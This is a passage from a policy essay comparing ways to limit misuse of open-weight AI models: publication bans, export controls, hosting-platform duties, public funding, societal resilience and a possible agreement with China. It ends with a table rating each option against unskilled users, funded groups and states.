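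A ban on publishing model weights would restrict attackers more directly, because they can't download weights that haven't been released. But most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so an American ban would cover few of them. It would also remove the American alternatives that many supporters of restrictions want to encourage.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), which shares its title with the LessWrong post on export rules, argues that restrictions can make misuse harder to see. People with no approved way to get what they need turn to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled chips. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had prohibited. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, also stresses the effect on poorer countries. Only 30 countries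 have public cloud centres with the processors AI needs, and elsewhere a small downloaded model may be the only one an institution can run under its own control.

The survey is good evidence that employees ignore bans, but it covers office workers who break company rules, not bioterrorists. Restrictions can't push criminals into unsupervised settings, because they already work in them. Gomes's argument is therefore strongest against bans on ordinary use and weaker against withholding one exceptionally dangerous model, particularly if honest users can get supervised access to it.

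Gomes proposes keeping models open and putting the controls in hardware. Future chips could prove what kind of job they were running, and unverified jobs would get only limited computing power. This could reveal a large reinforcement learning run. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes so little computing power that the scheme would do little to prevent it unless the limit were very low. The scheme also wouldn't cover chips already in use. Gomes acknowledges this problem and the danger to civil liberties.

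### Export rules

Export controls can't recall published weights, so they have to work at what Khawam calls chokepoints. Before publication, a government can restrict chip sales, foreign customers' access to a hosted model, and the transfer of private weights abroad. Amodei favours focusing on chips and chipmaking equipment.

The administration lifted its June restrictions on two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, nearly three weeks after imposing them, when Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the reversal shows how hard it is to sustain such a restriction while comparable abilities are available elsewhere. It is also debatable whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the Commerce Department had long advised that providing computing power over the internet did not.

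Requiring export licences for private weights could make companies guard them better, which would help against theft by a state. Extending the rule to open releases would fundamentally change them, because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model. Just Security objects that this would destroy the core of open access, discourage innovation at home and still do little about domestic misuse. A criminal in the United States wouldn't need an export licence to download an American model.

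Export rules mainly target foreign states and the companies that supply them. They also affect funded groups and amateurs indirectly, by delaying the models those people would download. The cost falls mainly on sellers of chips and AI services, who lose foreign customers.

### Duties on hosting platforms

"Hosting" can mean storing weights for people to download, as Hugging Face does, or running a model for customers on the host's own machines. The two kinds of host can take different measures against misuse.

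A download site can require uploaders to name the model they started from. It can also test popular modified models, remove those made for crime and close the accounts of repeat offenders. Tse and colleagues expect hosting platforms to share the work of reducing risk for models in the yellow zone. They also describe fingerprints, which are hidden signals in the weights that could link a modified model to its source, though further training can weaken them. China's standards committee TC260 recommends that developers and open-source communities work together on risk disclosure, prohibited uses and security obligations.

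Requiring hosting sites to take down models whose safeguards have been removed mainly affects unskilled users, who can't remove the safeguards themselves. If the only remaining copies are on obscure sites full of fakes and malicious software, many casual misusers will give up, but a professional team can make its own copy from the original weights. Takedowns also come too late for anyone who has already downloaded the model. If people download it 1,000 times a day and the site takes three days to act, about 3,000 copies will have been downloaded by then.

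A company that runs open-weight models for customers has much more power over their use than one that only releases the weights. It can filter requests, keep logs and shut off accounts, much like the provider of a closed model. This could matter for the largest open-weight models, which few amateurs can run at home. Customers could still rent chips and run the model themselves, but that takes more skill.

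The usual objection to liability is that it makes companies overcautious. According to Lawfare, some in Washington have discussed making companies liable for hosting any Chinese model. Under such a rule, a careful host might drop every Chinese model, including those that hospitals and researchers use, while careless foreign hosts kept them. A narrower duty to act on known criminal tools would fit BSA's principle that responsibility should depend on conduct.

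### Safe harbours and public support

Governments can also pay for safer open-weight models, or reward the companies that publish them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Gupta, Fuller and Speer, 2026) proposes giving the leading American laboratories an antitrust safe harbour, which they want. This legal protection would let competitors cooperate against threats such as theft and distillation. In return, a laboratory that used it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation.

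A fixed schedule for open releases would let businesses plan around American models. Releases are now occasional and voluntary, so businesses often build on Qwen or DeepSeek instead. But a schedule would put pressure on evaluators to pass each model in time. The laboratories might also refuse to agree to one. They keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation, since a rival with the weights can generate as many training examples as it likes.

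Hedlin prefers public funding. The government would set performance and safety criteria and promise to pay any American company whose open-weight model met them. The company bears the risk of failure, so the prize has to be large. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and would earn $1.2 billion without the prize. A $1 billion prize makes the project worthwhile only if the company thinks it has at least an 80% chance of winning. With a $4 billion prize, a 20% chance is enough. Hedlin thinks the programme would need tens of billions of dollars. He also proposes that some agencies favour secure American open-weight models when they buy AI, and that the leading laboratories sell other American companies the right to distil their models.

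Promoting American open models has wide political support. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote them and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House committees also list an American alternative first among their recommendations.

Neither proposal directly stops an attacker, who can choose the least protected model available. If the new American models are strong and their safeguards fail, these policies could make matters worse. The best argument for public funding is that it could pay for protections that companies have little commercial reason to develop. For example, the safety criteria could require developers to filter dangerous material out of the training data, a defence that has held up better than others so far. Hedlin hopes American researchers would share such methods with China, as the United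 States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia, but Chinese developers would still have to decide to use them.

### Resilience

Better defences limit the damage whichever model an attacker uses, including one that is already public. In the *Singapore Consensus*, Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a separate area of research in 2026 because growing misuse showed that prevention alone was not enough.

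In cybersecurity, the priority is to repair software faster. A hospital that cut the time it takes to install updates from twelve months to four would gain eight months, which matches the longest recent estimates of the capability lag in hacking. It could do this without agreement from Beijing or Silicon Valley, though it might need money for new equipment. BSA (2026) has launched a framework for voluntary partnerships that would give qualified security professionals priority access to the most capable models. This would help them find flaws sooner, but organizations would still have to install the repairs.

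Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences and check who is buying. An AI model can give instructions but can't supply the material, so screening can still hinder someone who has good instructions. It works well only if nearly all suppliers take part, and Bengio and colleagues want it to be global. Faster detection of outbreaks, stocks of protective equipment and spare vaccine capacity would reduce the harm if screening failed. They would also help against natural diseases, so they would be worth having even if no one used AI to make a weapon.

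Resilience also affects which models are safe to publish. Tse and colleagues would set the limit on releases by comparing the danger a release creates with the harm society can absorb, so a model that is too dangerous to release now might be acceptable after a few years of preparation. But an open release reaches every country at the same time, so a limit based on defences in Britain or the United States would leave poorly prepared countries exposed.

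Building resilience would make attacks harder for amateurs, funded groups and states, though a state can look for weaknesses that the defences don't cover. The main objection is that building these defences is slow and expensive. Amodei's argument about biology is partly that if pandemic defences take years to build and open-weight models trail closed ones by months, governments can't rely on catching up after a dangerous release.

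### An agreement with China

Most of the other options depend partly on China, whose companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. President Xi Jinping said in July that countries should encourage open source, but in the same speech he called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them.

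China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on the particular dangers of advanced systems. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert consider the alarm about this proposal overblown, because open-source technology would receive automatic approval. Some observers think its real purpose is to stop foreigners from buying Chinese start-ups. But if the proposal becomes law, officials will have a procedure they could later turn into a safety review.

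The Chinese government also has reasons to want open-weight releases to continue. The House committees cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and describe cheap exports as a way to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. They also mention reports that the government has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such restrictions would reduce misuse abroad even if the motive were commercial.

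Biology is the most promising subject for an agreement. Because a pandemic would threaten China as much as the United States, Amodei thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible. The two governments could agree to bar companies from publishing models that fail a common biology test. This would be easier to verify than a pause in training, because anyone can download and test a published model, whereas a training run can stay hidden. But a published model can't be recalled, so the tests would have to come before release. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 shows that foreign evaluators can do some of this work.

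Hedlin argues that the United States would negotiate more credibly if it had strong open-weight models of its own, because both sides would then give something up. Without them, an American proposal could look like an attempt to cripple a competitor. This is a fair point, but a biology test that also covered closed models would bind American companies too, and it wouldn't have to wait for the United States to build an open-weight industry. Gomes would eventually like an international institution with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

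An agreement on publication wouldn't stop either government from developing dangerous models in private. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian state will train a powerful model in secret and give it only to its army and security services. Developers in other countries could also publish dangerous weights unless their governments joined the agreement.

### The options against three threats

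The ratings below assume that governments carry out each policy competently. They are judgements, since nobody has measured how much any of these options would reduce misuse.

| Option | Unskilled user of a modified model | Funded group running RL | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Strong for new models if a failed test blocks publication | Strong for new models if the test imitates a group with a similar budget | Weak, because it can train or steal a model |
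| Staged release | Strong while the weights stay private | Strong while the weights stay private | Weak, because of theft |
| Ban on business use | None | None | None |
| Ban on publishing | Weak from one country, strong for new models if all the main developers' countries join | The same | Weak |
| Export rules | Weak, by delaying better models | Weak, for the same reason | Moderate, mainly through chips |
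| Duties on hosting platforms | Moderate | Weak | None |
| Safe harbour and public support | Weak, unless the safer methods spread | Weak | None |
| Resilience | Moderate to strong | Moderate | Weak to moderate |
| Agreement with China on publication | Strong for new models, none for existing ones | Strong for new models, none for existing ones | Weak, because private models remain |
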